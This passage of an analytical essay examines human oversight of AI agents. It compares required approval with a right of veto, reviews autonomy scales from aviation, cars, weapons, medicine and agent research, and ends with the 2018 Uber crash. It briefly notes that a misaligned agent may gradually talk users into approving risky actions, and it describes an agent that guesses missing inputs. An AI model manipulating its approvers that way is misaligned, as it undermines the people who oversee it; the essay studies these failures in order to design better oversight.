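where the brackets mean rounding down. With p = 0.95 and τ = 0.5, checks can be 13 steps apart, so a task of 100 steps needs eight. Suppose each check corrects 99 per cent of the errors that reach it and never damages correct work. The chance that at least one of the eight checks leaves an error in place is then at most 3.8 per cent. With a single check at the end, the chance that an error survives is at most 1 per cent.

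The eight checks do worse because each is another chance to miss an error. The comparison slightly understates their value, since a later check may catch what an earlier one missed. It also assumes that a checker is as good at finding an error in 100 steps as in 13, and a final check comes too late if step 40 deleted the customer records. But Li and colleagues point out that people also sometimes "correct" work that was right. If each checker spoiled 1 per cent of correct work, the figure for eight checks would rise to about 7.7 per cent. Li and colleagues leave open whether intermediate checks are worthwhile.

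They also object that Chiodo and colleagues take the human's answers as given, without asking when a system needs them or what justifies relying on them. They give the example of a reference in a scientific paper. A real reference and an invented one can look identical, so even a careful reader has to search the literature to find out whether the cited work exists. Similarly, a clerk could answer twenty questions about an invoice without discovering that the supplier is fictitious, when one phone call would reveal it. The information people can get from outside the system may therefore matter more than how often they answer its questions.

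Researchers who study AI debate use the same mathematical model of the human as an oracle, but try to ask it as few questions as possible. In a debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) states the goal of solving broad classes of problems while asking the human few questions. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) adds a more realistic oracle, which may give different answers to the same question.

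*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proves that a judge may need to read very little. One debater writes out every step of a computation. The other either accepts it or points to a wrong step, and the judge checks only that step. For a computation of s steps, the judge reads at most log₂ s + 3 bits. With about a million steps, that is 23 bits, of which 20 are for finding the disputed step and three are for checking it.

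The proof shows that a judge can settle the result of a very large computation by answering a few well-chosen questions. But it assumes debaters of unlimited ability and a judge who makes no mistake on the deciding step, so it doesn't establish that a fallible person could supervise a real system this way. Chiodo and colleagues argue that more real questions give a person more power to shape the result, but safety depends at least as much on which questions the system asks and whether the person can answer them.

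### Is a yes-or-no approval trivial?

Baum and Laux count a mandatory sign-off as a gate, so the clerk in the approval version is in the loop. Chiodo and colleagues instead classify the arrangement as trivial monitoring, which they equate with a human *on* the loop. If the clerk says yes, the output is the transfer the agent prepared, and if the clerk says no, the machine halts, which they do not count as a possible output. The question put to the clerk is therefore not real, because the answer cannot lead to a different transfer.

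The three versions of the payments example come out like this:

| Version | Baum and Laux | Chiodo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Missing facts | In the loop | One real question; close to an endpoint action |
| Approval | In the loop | Trivial monitoring |
| Veto | On the loop | Trivial monitoring |

Baum and Laux's test concerns whether the system depends on the clerk. A payment that needs the clerk's approval is blocked if the clerk doesn't respond, whereas a payment that the clerk can only veto goes through. Chiodo and colleagues measure the range of results that the clerk's answers can select, which is the same for approval and veto because both let the clerk choose only between this transfer and none. Dependence matters to a company planning for the clerk's holidays, while range matters to one that wants to know whether the clerk can redirect a payment to the right supplier.

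Small changes to the task can move a sign-off from one of Chiodo and colleagues' types to another. If the clerk can correct the amount as well as refuse it, the clerk has a real question to answer. The same is true if a refusal counts as a result. When a bank officer turns down a loan, the applicant receives a decision, so "yes" and "no" are two different outputs and the officer performs an endpoint action. Whoever describes the system chooses whether a "no" counts as a result or as the absence of one, and the type depends on that choice.

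"Trivial" is also a misleading word for the power to stop something. A clerk who can only refuse a €40,000 payment can't choose where the money goes, but can prevent it from being paid on a forged invoice. Chiodo and colleagues accept that stopping a machine can be a crucial safety role, but they call it trivial because it leaves the computation unchanged.

They are less consistent about people who have a real choice and don't use it. They discuss banks that turned a credit agency's scores straight into loan decisions, and conclude that the banks had moved from endpoint action into trivial monitoring. But by their own definition, the banks still faced a real question, since they could have decided otherwise. The banks' behaviour had become predictable, which is what Douer and Meyer's measure is designed to detect. It seems clearer to separate the range of choices a person has from how the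 person uses it, as Baum and Laux separate being in the loop from providing oversight.

### Judging with the machine or through it

A person with many options may still add little to a decision if the machine has supplied all the grounds for choosing. Baum and Laux therefore also classify human involvement by how the person forms a judgement. In *complementary* intelligence, the person and the machine each form their own judgement, and the process then combines them. In *hybrid* intelligence, the person relies on the machine's account of the situation to form a judgement. Baum and Laux distinguish the two by whether the person could in principle have reached the same judgement without the machine.

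A judge deciding on parole may receive a risk score, which estimates how likely the prisoner is to reoffend. The judge weighs the score alongside the law, the facts of the case and an impression of the prisoner. This judgement is complementary, because the judge could have reached the same view without the score. A surgeon may operate with an augmented-reality system that combines earlier scans, live sensor readings and an AI's classification of tissue, and projects the result into the surgeon's field of view. The system shows boundaries beneath the surface that the surgeon could not otherwise see. The surgeon could not form a judgement with the same content without it, so the judgement is hybrid.

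The judge and the surgeon are both required partners, but people with an optional override can also judge in either way. A supervisor who watches warehouse robots and steps in using personal knowledge of the warehouse makes a complementary judgement. Baum and Laux's hybrid case is an intensive-care doctor who has used an early-warning system for so long that its predictions have changed the doctor's own sense of which patients are in danger. The doctor's judgement then depends partly on the system even when the doctor overrides it.

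Hybrid judgement can be better than the person's judgement alone, which is why a surgeon would want an AI overlay that marks tissue boundaries. But it also makes the person less able to catch the AI's mistakes. If the overlay puts a boundary in the wrong place, the surgeon sees it in the wrong place, whereas a judge who doubts an AI's score can compare it with the case file.

People who have independent means of checking a system's output may not use them. Baum and Laux cite Green and Chen's finding that algorithmic risk assessments can systematically change people's decisions and sometimes make them worse. The test depends only on what the person could have done in principle, so a clerk who reads only the agent's summary still counts as complementary as long as the original invoice is one click away.

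## Where autonomy scales place required and optional humans

Engineers have long used numbered scales to describe how much a person decides. An *autonomy level* is a rank on a scale of how far designers let a system act without a person. Such scales now appear in car standards, weapons policy, medical billing and proposals for certifying AI agents.

A system either requires a person or doesn't, and at any level on any scale, the test is usually whether the system can finish if the person never responds. The payments agent can't finish if the clerk must approve each transfer, but it can if the clerk can only veto. Few scales mark this boundary clearly, though a company choosing between the two arrangements would want them to.

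### Ten levels with a break in the middle

The best-known scale comes from Sheridan and Verplank (1978), who studied remotely operated undersea vehicles in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) restated it in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation*. In plain words, the later version runs:

1. The computer gives no help, and the human decides and does everything.
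2. The computer offers a complete set of options.
3. It narrows the options down to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the human approves.
6. It gives the human a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, then always informs the human.
8. It acts, and informs the human only if asked.
9. It acts, and informs the human only if it decides to.
10. It decides everything and acts, ignoring the human.

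If the human never responds, nothing happens at levels 1 to 5, but the computer acts anyway at levels 6 to 10. Baum and Laux single out the step from 5 to 6 because it replaces required human approval with an optional human override, yet the numbering makes it look like just another increase in machine authority.

In the payments example, the step from level 4 to level 5 matters much less than the step from level 5 to level 6. At level 4, the agent suggests a transfer and the clerk types it into the bank's website. At level 5, the clerk clicks "approve" and the agent does the typing, which saves the clerk a minute. At level 6, the agent makes the transfer unless the clerk vetoes it in time, so a forged invoice that arrives while the clerk is ill gets paid.

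Another break comes just above level 6. From level 7 upwards, the human learns of an action only after it has happened, if at all. That leaves level 6 as the only one of the ten levels at which the human can override the action itself. Even that level covers very different arrangements, from a clerk with an hour to veto an action to one with two seconds. In the 1978 version the computer told the human in plenty of time to stop it, while the 2000 version restricts the time.

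The scale ranks machines by how much authority they have, so it is right to place one that needs no approval above one that does. Parasuraman and colleagues also did not intend a single number to describe a whole system. They distinguished four functions, each with its own level: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The payments agent might read and match invoices without help but wait for approval before it sends money. Four ranks describe this agent much better than one would, though a reader still has to know that the important boundary lies between 5 and 6.

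### Cars that cannot simply wait

SAE J3016, a standard from the engineering association SAE International, ranks driving features from level 0, with no sustained automation, to level 5, at which the car can drive itself wherever a person could. At levels 1 and 2, the car helps with steering, speed or both, but the driver must watch the road throughout. At level 3, the car does all the driving under certain conditions, but a person must be ready to take over when the car signals for it. At level 4, the car also handles its own failures, again under certain conditions.

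The payments agent can wait indefinitely for the clerk because a held payment usually does little harm, but a car at motorway speed can't wait like that for its driver. For a car, "Can it finish?" therefore means asking both whether it can reach safety alone and whether it can reach its destination alone.

If the driver of a level 2 car falls asleep, the car may keep steering for some time, but level 2 does not guarantee that it can handle whatever is ahead. The car needs an alert driver to be safe, yet nothing makes it stop without one. Similarly, nothing stops the payments agent when it lacks a budget code, so it guesses one.

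After a level 3 car alerts the person to take over, it has to keep driving for at least several seconds. Some designs brake to a stop if nobody takes over, but the standard does not require this at level 3. A level 4 car must be able to reach what the standard calls a minimal risk condition, such as a stop on the hard shoulder, without help from anyone inside. Level 4 is therefore the first level at which the person is not needed for safety.

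A level 4 taxi may stop safely in front of a blocked road and then need advice from a worker in a control centre before it can continue. The 2021 version of the standard calls this remote assistance, and a car that uses it can still be at level 4. A car at the second-highest level may therefore need a human's help to complete a trip.

### Weapons that choose and weapons that wait

The US weapons policy, Directive 3000.09, has named categories instead of numbers. The directive dates from 2012. As the Federation of American Scientists reported, it defined an autonomous weapon system as one that, after somebody has switched it on, can choose targets and attack them with no further action by an operator. The 2023 version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), kept the substance of this definition and distinguished two kinds of weapon that bear on the human's role:

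- A *semi-autonomous* weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. It may find candidates, track them and steer itself to the chosen one.
- An *operator-supervised autonomous* weapon selects and engages targets by itself, but an operator can step in and stop it.

If the operator never responds, a semi-autonomous weapon doesn't fire, but a supervised one does. At least for the choice of target, semi-autonomous weapons therefore require a human partner, while supervised weapons only allow a human override. Once launched, a semi-autonomous missile can home in on the target its operator chose without further human involvement.

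Under the directive, most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding, while purely semi-autonomous ones are exempt. Some supervised weapons are also exempt, including those that defend bases or crewed ships against attacks too fast or too numerous to handle one by one, provided they fire only at materiel, such as incoming missiles, and not at people. Requiring an operator to approve each shot would defeat the purpose of such a defence.

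For weapons that undergo review, the senior officials are required partners in building the weapon but not in firing it. The directive's general standard is looser still, requiring that all these weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". An operator can exercise that judgment by choosing each target, and a commander can exercise it by deciding when to switch on a defensive gun. If an autonomous weapon cannot complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits that its commander intended, it must break off or get further input from an operator before continuing.

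These definitions are under revision. *Defining Autonomy*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the secretary of defense 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that. CSIS argues that the definition should cover the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike, as well as the drone that delivers the explosive. This reopens the problem of where a process begins and ends. For example, an operator who clicks on the only target the software offers has selected it in the directive's sense, though the software did nearly all the choosing.

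*Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, describes an April 2026 revision of military targeting doctrine. The revision foresees a move from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would cross the break between levels 5 and 6 on the ten-level scale. It also warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The two accounts are compatible because the official was describing present practice, while the doctrine describes a possible future.

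There is even less agreement on terms outside the Pentagon, and international forums have no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons (Congressional Research Service, 2026). In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) considers this lack of agreement a critical gap as the Pentagon brings AI into its weapons, and argues for updating the existing definitions instead of replacing them. The wording can matter a great deal in a contract. In early 2026, the Pentagon took coercive measures against the AI company Anthropic after the company refused to drop safeguards against the use of its models in "fully autonomous" weapons, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The directive doesn't define that category, so it doesn't establish whether a weapon with a supervising operator would count.

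### "Autonomous" medicine that needs a doctor

The American Medical Association maintains CPT, a set of billing codes that American doctors and insurers use. In 2022 the association added Appendix S, which sorts medical AI into three classes by the work the machine does. *Assistive* AI detects relevant data, for instance by marking a suspicious spot on a scan. *Augmentative* AI analyses or measures data to produce something clinically meaningful. Both need a physician or another qualified professional to interpret the output and write the report. *Autonomous* AI interprets the data and draws its own conclusions.

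The autonomous class has three levels:

- At level I, the AI offers a diagnosis or options for treatment, and a professional must act to put them into effect.
- At level II, it initiates the diagnosis or treatment, with an alert and a chance to override, and a professional may still have to act.
- At level III, it initiates treatment, and a professional who disagrees has to take the initiative to contest it.

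Suppose software diagnoses eye disease from a photograph of a diabetic patient's retina, but no doctor ever looks at the result. At level I, the patient goes untreated, because a doctor is a required partner for treatment. At level III, treatment begins anyway, because the doctor has only an optional override. The system is called "autonomous" in both cases. Level II could fit either arrangement, because of the word "may" in its definition.

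The classes suit a billing system, which has to establish whether a professional did the interpretation. A hospital manager who wants to know what happens to patients over a holiday weekend would also need to know a product's level within the autonomous class. For level II, the manager would also have to find out how the particular product works.

### Why the approver ranks near the top

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, base their scale on the role of an agent's user:

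- Level 1, *operator*: the user plans and directs the work and calls on the agent for help.
- Level 2, *collaborator*: both plan and do parts of the work, and the user can take over the agent's part at any time.
- Level 3, *consultant*: the agent plans and does most of the work but asks for the user's expertise and preferences. The user can request changes but may be unable to take over.
- Level 4, *approver*: the agent contacts the user only when it is stuck, needs something like a password, or wants a sign-off on a consequential action.
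- Level 5, *observer*: the user can read a log of what the agent does and press an emergency off switch.

"Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents" defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement, and distinguishes it from skill and power. An agent that can use only a calculator has little power, but it is highly autonomous if it runs all day unsupervised. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action. Developers can therefore deliberately choose an agent's level of autonomy, whatever its capabilities.

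The paper illustrates the levels by giving the same agent the same request five times, to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022. The level 4 agent draws up a plan and shows it to the user without asking for comments. When articles require a login, it asks for passwords and skips any articles it still can't open. When an analysis tool needs an access key that the user doesn't have, it changes the analysis. Before it writes the final report, it proposes a format and waits for the user to confirm. A user who never responds would therefore get no report, even though the only open question is its format.

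The approver is indispensable at that point, but the role ranks one step below full autonomy because the scale measures how often and how fully the agent involves its user. A single approval at the end counts as very little involvement. An agent at level 3 asks its user what the report should contain, while one at level 4 picks a format and asks only whether the user accepts it.

But this means that an agent that requires a person can rank as more autonomous than one that doesn't. Suppose one payments agent talks to the clerk every morning about which bills to pay first, and treats an hour of silence as consent. Another works alone all day but sends no payments until the clerk clicks "approve". The first resembles level 3 and the second level 4. If a forged invoice arrives while the clerk is ill, the first agent pays it after an hour, while the second waits for approval. Feng and colleagues'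 definition of the consultant allows this because they do not specify what an agent should do when a consultation goes unanswered.

There is still a good argument for ranking the approver high. Feng and colleagues imagine a safety test of whether an agent can earn money by itself. A level 5 agent succeeds, and a level 4 agent fails because it needs somebody to approve a step. If any user would approve it with one click, the two agents are about equally risky in practice. They also list ways approval can fail: users may lose interest and rubber-stamp requests, a misaligned agent (one whose objective conflicts with its user's) may gradually talk them into approving risky actions, and an agent may not recognise which actions are consequential enough to ask about. These arguments all concern a user who is present and careless, so they give no reason to treat the two agents alike when the user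 is absent.

Feng and colleagues' proposed test for an agent's level comes close to measuring what happens when nobody responds. An evaluator first runs the agent on a set of tasks without help. If it reaches a chosen success rate, it counts as level 5. If it falls short, the evaluator adds approvals, then advice, and so on, and the least help it needs to succeed determines its level. An agent that waits for approval would fail the first round, as it should. But the payments agent that treats silence as consent would pass and count as level 5, although its user's role resembles the one at level 3. So would an agent that guesses missing budget codes, as long as it guesses right often enough.

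### When partnership is optional

Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025), in *Future of Work with AI Agents*, turn the ranking round. Their Human Agency Scale rises with the importance of the human:

- H1: the AI handles the task entirely on its own.
- H2: the AI needs minimal human input for optimal performance.
- H3: the AI and the human form an equal partnership and outperform either alone.
- H4: the AI requires human input to complete the task successfully.
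- H5: the AI cannot function without continuous human involvement.

The definition of H3, "equal partnership," compares the pair with either party working alone, so each must be able to produce some result without the other, even though the name suggests that each needs the other. If the payments clerk and the agent catch more errors together than separately, their work is at H3, and the agent can carry on after the clerk goes home, though with more errors. H2 and H3 are both cases of soft dependence, and at H2 the human is needed only for the best performance. The human becomes necessary only at H4 and H5. At H4 the human is necessary only for success, so an AI without help might still produce a bad result.

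Shao and colleagues draw their main line lower, between H2 and H3. They consider tasks below it suited to automation and tasks above it suited to augmentation, in which AI strengthens human work. That division helps a developer decide whether an agent needs good ways to communicate, but it groups tasks that people merely improve with tasks that fail without them.

The scale also describes what a task needs, regardless of any rules somebody has added. Sending a bank transfer is H1 for a competent agent, even in a company that forbids the agent to send one without the clerk's approval. The same step could have an approver on Feng and colleagues' scale.

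### What workers wanted

Shao and colleagues used the scale to measure how involved people want to be in their own jobs once AI can help. From a US Department of Labor database, they selected tasks that people do on computers at least monthly. They then surveyed workers who did those tasks, recruiting them through two online work platforms and LinkedIn. After dropping occupations with fewer than ten respondents, they had ratings from 1,500 workers on 844 tasks in 104 occupations. At least two of 52 AI experts also rated what current AI made feasible for each task. The survey ran from January to May 2025.

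H3 was the level workers most often wanted in 47 of the 104 occupations. Workers and experts chose the same level for 26.9 per cent of tasks. Workers wanted a larger human role than experts thought necessary for 47.5 per cent, leaving about a quarter for which they wanted a smaller one. According to the project's website, Stanford SALT Lab's *Future of Work with AI Agents*, the workers' choice was two levels higher than the experts' choice for 16.4 per cent of tasks.

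Editors were the only workers who chose H5 more often than any other level, and the experts placed only mathematicians and aerospace engineers mainly at H5. The experts placed 16 occupations mainly at H1, including computer programmers and travel agents. They rated the AI of early 2025, so their answers are a poor guide to what AI can do now. They also agreed only moderately with one another, scoring 0.51 on a measure where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance.

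The workers' preferences should go out of date more slowly, but the question's wording limits what they show. Workers rated "how much collaboration between you and the AI system would be needed" to complete the task effectively, from "no collaboration needed" to "essential collaboration needed". This scale measures the amount of collaboration, so a worker who ticks "considerable" may mean only that the work would go much better with a lot of discussion. That answer is still counted as H4, whose definition makes human input a condition of success. The popularity of H3 is good evidence that people want to work with AI instead of handing tasks over, but weak evidence that they want AI to be unable to proceed without them.

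Workers could want a part in the work and still favour automation. For 46.1 per cent of tasks, workers' average rating favoured letting AI do the task for them, even after the researchers had prompted them to think about job losses and how much they enjoyed the task. The most common reason was to free time for more valuable work.

### A quarter of a million conversations

*Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applied the same scale to what people actually do. The researchers studied 249,834 conversations, sampled at random from Claude.ai between 25 April and 9 May 2026. To protect privacy, Anthropic, which runs the site, had a language model label each conversation and gave them only grouped results.

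The model put 72 per cent of the conversations it could rate at H4 and 18.2 per cent at H1 or H2. The share at H1 or H2 varied widely with the task:

- creating presentation slides: 58.7 per cent
- converting documents to another format: 53.3 per cent
- creating spreadsheets: 42.9 per cent
- personal medical guidance: 4.9 per cent
- fixing consumer hardware: 4.2 per cent

Within nearly every kind of task, conversations nonetheless covered the whole autonomy scale. The same chatbot, on the same kind of task, worked almost alone for one user and under close direction for another. A level on this scale therefore describes a particular use of a product, and a buyer could not determine it from the product alone.

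The 72 per cent of conversations may include some in which people were not necessary, because the H4 option combined leading a task with being required for it. Its label was "human leads, AI assists", but the definition next to it was that the AI "requires human input to successfully complete the task". Someone who rewrites a cover letter with Claude six times is leading, even if the first draft would have got the interview, while a payments clerk who only supplies a budget code is required but does not lead.

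A transcript also records only what the user did. The model could determine whether the user was necessary only by estimating what Claude would have produced if the user had stopped replying, and a chatbot normally waits for the next message whether or not the task requires one. The 72 per cent is better read as the share of conversations in which people stayed actively in charge.

The labels may also contain errors. For each category, the researchers compared the model's labels with their own on ten public conversations. The labels matched 56 per cent of the time at first, and the researchers revised the instructions until all ten matched. Because they tuned the instructions on those same conversations, the perfect score is weak evidence of accuracy on new ones, and privacy rules prevented them from checking labels against the Claude.ai conversations. The sample also left out Anthropic's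 products for agents, such as Claude Code, which can work for long stretches between messages. Whether the system can finish without a reply matters most for these products.

### The scales side by side

The table sorts every level by what happens if the person never responds.

| Scale | The person is required | It depends | The system finishes without the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten levels of automation | 1–5 | | 6, unless the person vetoes in time; 7–10 |
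| SAE J3016, for a safe outcome | 0–2 | 3: some cars stop themselves | 4, under set conditions; 5 |
| Directive 3000.09, for choosing a target | Semi-autonomous | | Operator-supervised and other autonomous weapons |
| CPT Appendix S, for treatment | Assistive; augmentative; autonomous I | Autonomous II | Autonomous III |
| User roles (Feng and colleagues) | 1, operator; 4, approver, for any action that needs a sign-off | 2, collaborator; 3, consultant | 5, observer |
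| Human Agency Scale (Shao and colleagues) | H4, H5 | | H1; H2 and H3, with worse results |

The number 4 means something different on each of four scales. A level 4 computer suggests an action and leaves the rest to a human. A level 4 car can keep itself safe without a human. A level 4 agent works alone until it needs a sign-off, and a task at H4 fails without a person. People can tell almost nothing about whether a "level 4" product needs a human unless they know which scale the seller is using.

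### What to add to a rank

Even when the scale is known, a single rank combines facts that can vary separately. A system gets one rank even if its steps need different amounts of human involvement, as when the payments agent reads invoices on its own but waits for a person before sending money. The rank also doesn't show whether the person is there because the machine lacks an ability or because a rule requires it, so you can't tell from it whether a better model would remove the need.

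A rank can also leave out who starts the work. *Human-AI Collaboration* (Weiss, 2026) separates autonomy, the scope of what the AI does independently, from initiative, how readily it acts without a prompt. One payments agent might begin on each invoice as it arrives but stop for approval every time. Another might wait for the clerk to press "start" and then pay the whole pile. Both need the clerk, the first for every payment and the second only to begin, and a single ranking can't capture that difference.

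Autonomy scales are meant to leave out detail. A buyer comparing a dozen products cannot study the design of each, and a regulator needs categories to attach rules to. Feng and colleagues propose *autonomy certificates* for such uses. An independent body would test an agent and certify the highest level at which it may operate, given its model, tools and setting. Auditors could then concentrate on long-term planning in agents at levels 4 and 5, and on how well agents at levels 2 and 3 ask for advice. Developers could avoid building a team entirely out of level 1 agents, which would all wait for instructions.

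Directive 3000.09 shows that simple categories can work. Its main categories are useful partly because they divide weapons at the point where the operator stops being necessary. A certificate for "at most level 4" would not establish whether a payments agent needs a human to approve its actions. On Feng and colleagues' scale, users of a level 4 agent can choose which actions need approval, so two agents with the same certificate could treat a €40,000 transfer differently, one holding it for approval and the other sending it.

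The remedy is to keep the level and add, for each consequential action, what the system does if no one responds. For the payments agent, the addition might read: "Level 4. Transfers above €2,000 wait until someone approves them. Smaller ones go out after an hour unless someone objects." A buyer can understand this without knowing any scale, and an inspector can check it by submitting one invoice of each size and responding to neither. The inspector would have to repeat the check whenever the agent's tools or settings changed, as Feng and colleagues require for their certificates, because a new software default could let the larger transfers go out without approval too, while the agent stayed at level 4.

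## Required approval compared with a right of veto

Some simple arithmetic shows what a company gains and loses by requiring the clerk's approval instead of giving the clerk a veto.

Suppose the agent proposes 1,000 payments, of which 20 are wrong. The clerk reviews 90 per cent of the 1,000 in time. Among those, the clerk catches 70 per cent of the wrong payments and mistakenly rejects 2 per cent of the good ones.

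The clerk therefore reads 18 wrong payments and 882 good ones, misses an average of 5.4 of the wrong ones, and rejects about 18 of the good ones. The remaining 100 payments, 2 wrong and 98 good, go unread. They wait if the company requires approval, but all go out if the clerk has only a veto.

| | Required approval | Veto |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong payments that go out | 5.4 | 5.4 + 2 = 7.4 |
| Good payments that don't | 18 + 98 = 116 | 18 |

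Required approval stops two more wrong payments than a right of veto does, but it also delays 98 more good ones. It is worthwhile only if a wrong payment costs more than 49 times as much as a delayed good one.

The clerk's skill doesn't affect this break-even point if it is the same under both arrangements, because the arrangements differ only in what happens to unread payments. If a share p of all payments is wrong, the unread pile contains (1 − p)/p good payments for every wrong one. This ratio is 49 when p = 0.02, but 999 for a better agent that makes only one mistake in 1,000 payments. A rule that made sense for the first agent may therefore cost more than it saves with the better one.

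Whether to require approval also depends on the size of the payment. If a wrong payment loses the whole amount, requiring approval for a €40,000 transfer is worthwhile as long as the delay costs less than about €800. For a €200 transfer, the limit is about €4. This is a good reason to require approval only above a set value.

Rubber-stamping can also eliminate approval's safety advantage. If the clerk catches a share d of the wrong payments, 18 × (1 − d) get through, which equals the veto's 7.4 when d is about 0.59. If routine lowers the clerk's detection rate from 70 per cent to below 59 per cent, required approval lets through more wrong payments than a veto would with a clerk who still catches 70 per cent, and it still delays the correct ones.

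That margin of 11 points depends on how many payments go unread. If the clerk reads 99 per cent of them, the catch rate can fall by only one point before approval is no safer than a veto. If the clerk reads only half, approval is safer even if the clerk catches nothing, because the unread half stays unpaid.

But if 100 transfers are waiting and suppliers are calling, the clerk may approve the whole batch without reading it. The two wrong payments then go out with the 98 good ones, as they would under a veto.

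### When waiting does the harm

A car that needed its driver's approval before every emergency stop would hit whatever was ahead if the driver was slow to answer. A needless stop can also cause an accident, but it usually does much less damage, so the car should brake by default.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example from finance. In card fraud detection, a model accepts or declines each purchase within milliseconds, too fast for a person to approve each decision. Under the paper's scheme, software confines the model to pre-set rules, and a person learns of its actions afterwards.

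The same agent may need both arrangements. Suppose the payments agent detects that somebody is draining the company's account. Every minute spent waiting for approval to freeze it could cost money, while the clerk can lift a mistaken freeze in the morning. The company could sensibly let the agent freeze the account by itself, subject to the clerk's override, but require approval before it sends a large sum.

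### Pilots who approved the wrong thing

The 70 per cent in the arithmetic is invented, and people may do much worse. Some of the best evidence comes from aviation, where researchers call required approval "management by consent" and the veto arrangement "management by exception". The two arrangements correspond to levels 5 and 6 of the classic ten-level scale.

In *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, Olson and Sarter (2001) had 30 Boeing 757 pilots fly eight descent scenarios while responding to air traffic control instructions. The automation proposed actions, which the pilots could refuse. Each scenario contained a different conflict. In some, the instruction combined incompatible goals, and in others the automation carried out the instruction inappropriately.

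The pilots often missed the conflict and let the action go ahead, especially under time pressure. They did particularly badly when the problem lay in how the automation carried out the instruction, and worst when it did more than they expected. In the payments example, the equivalent would be approving €900 for a supplier without noticing that the agent was also about to pay two old invoices the company disputes.

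Olson and Sarter attribute the missed conflicts to poor feedback from the automation and to the pilots' difficulty in predicting what it would do. Telling the pilots to try harder would fix neither problem. Every scenario in the experiment contained a conflict, which is very unlikely to be true of ordinary flights. Pilots who rarely meet a conflict have less reason to look for one, so they might catch a smaller share of them at work.

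The same two researchers surveyed 206 airline pilots, who strongly preferred management by consent, mainly because they wanted control. High workload, time pressure and less critical tasks shifted their preferences towards management by exception. Automation had surprised 78 per cent of them, and many found it too easy or too difficult to override, or both. The survey is good evidence of what pilots want, but the experiment suggests that the right to consent gives them less control than they may think, because they can refuse only what they notice.

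### Deciding when to step in

A person with a veto has fewer decisions to make, but has to work out when to make them. Dekker and Woods (1999), in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, studied this problem for a proposed air traffic control system in which aircraft would choose their own routes and controllers would step in only when something went wrong.

In the exercise they describe most fully, they gathered four controllers, a pilot and a flight dispatcher around a mock radar display. Two streams of traffic were about to cross. One aircraft had just reported starting to climb when its radio and altitude reporting failed. The participants did not know its altitude or where its pilot meant to land.

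One controller wanted to take charge of all the incoming aircraft immediately. Others objected that this would be a scramble and would waste airspace. If every pilot announced each manoeuvre, the messages would overwhelm the controllers. They could take charge of only the leading aircraft, but others nearby would still be choosing their own paths. They considered a general warning, but couldn't say what the silent aircraft would do. In the end they wondered whether they had to do anything.

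Dekker and Woods call this a double bind. A controller who steps in early has little evidence to justify it and has to restrict many aircraft, but one who waits for evidence may have no time left to use it. The group was small and worked from still images, so the exercise can't establish how often real controllers would face this bind. But it had no time limit, and time pressure would have made the problem harder.

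The clerk with an hour to veto a payment can face the same problem. Suppose a familiar supplier's invoice shows a new bank account. If the clerk stops every such payment without checking, most of the suppliers affected will be honest and will complain. If the clerk phones to check, the supplier may call back after the money has gone. With required approval, the clerk can wait until the next day for an answer. The arithmetic leaves out this advantage because it uses the same share of errors caught for both arrangements.

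An alarm does not remove the difficulty, because someone has to choose when it goes off. Too early, and it flags situations that would have resolved themselves; too late, and the person takes over in the middle of a crisis. Dekker and Woods recommend that the machine instead continuously report how hard it is working to stay on target, so that the supervisor can look into a problem before taking over.

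Experience may not help much either. A close call is expected to make controllers step in earlier next time. But when they step in early, they can't see whether they needed to, so they may drift back to waiting longer, until another close call occurs.

Supervisors may also lose the skill they need to step in, as the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in "Ironies of Automation" (1983). Engineers automate most of a job and leave the operator the tasks they can't automate. The operator then gets little practice at the ordinary work and has the exhausting task of monitoring it, but must still take over in the rare difficult case. Such an operator needs more training than before.

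Mitchell and colleagues extend this to people who supervise AI agents, including those who approve each action, and argue that overseeing wears down the abilities it requires. The loss should be greatest for someone who only holds a veto. An approver who reads the invoices at least practises reading them, but a clerk who hasn't stopped a payment in a year may no longer remember how to trace an order by hand.

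### The Uber crash

In March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she walked her bicycle across the road at night, away from a crosswalk. A safety operator was in the driver's seat. The main official account is the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the US agency that investigates transport accidents. According to the NTSB, the operator had been operating the car for about 19 minutes. The agency's findings give this sequence:

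- **5.6 seconds before impact:** the car detected Herzberg. It was travelling at 43 miles per hour, which puts it a little over 100 metres away.
- **Over the next four seconds:** the software repeatedly changed its classification of her and so could not predict her path, as Smart Cities Dive reported. Its designers had not allowed for people who cross outside a crosswalk.
- **1.2 seconds before:** the software identified a bicycle moving into the car's path. By then, with about 23 metres left, it was too late to brake safely and avoid her, according to WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian*.
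- **Less than a second before:** the operator began to steer.
- **Impact:** the car struck Herzberg at 39 miles per hour, a speed given by Streetsblog LA (2018).
- **Less than a second after:** the operator braked.

Police concluded that the operator had been watching a television show. Uber had disabled emergency braking while the computer was driving to avoid erratic behaviour, and expected the operator to brake. But the car did not alert the operator to take over, as TechRadar's *Here's what the initial report into the fatal Uber self-driving car crash reveals* explains.

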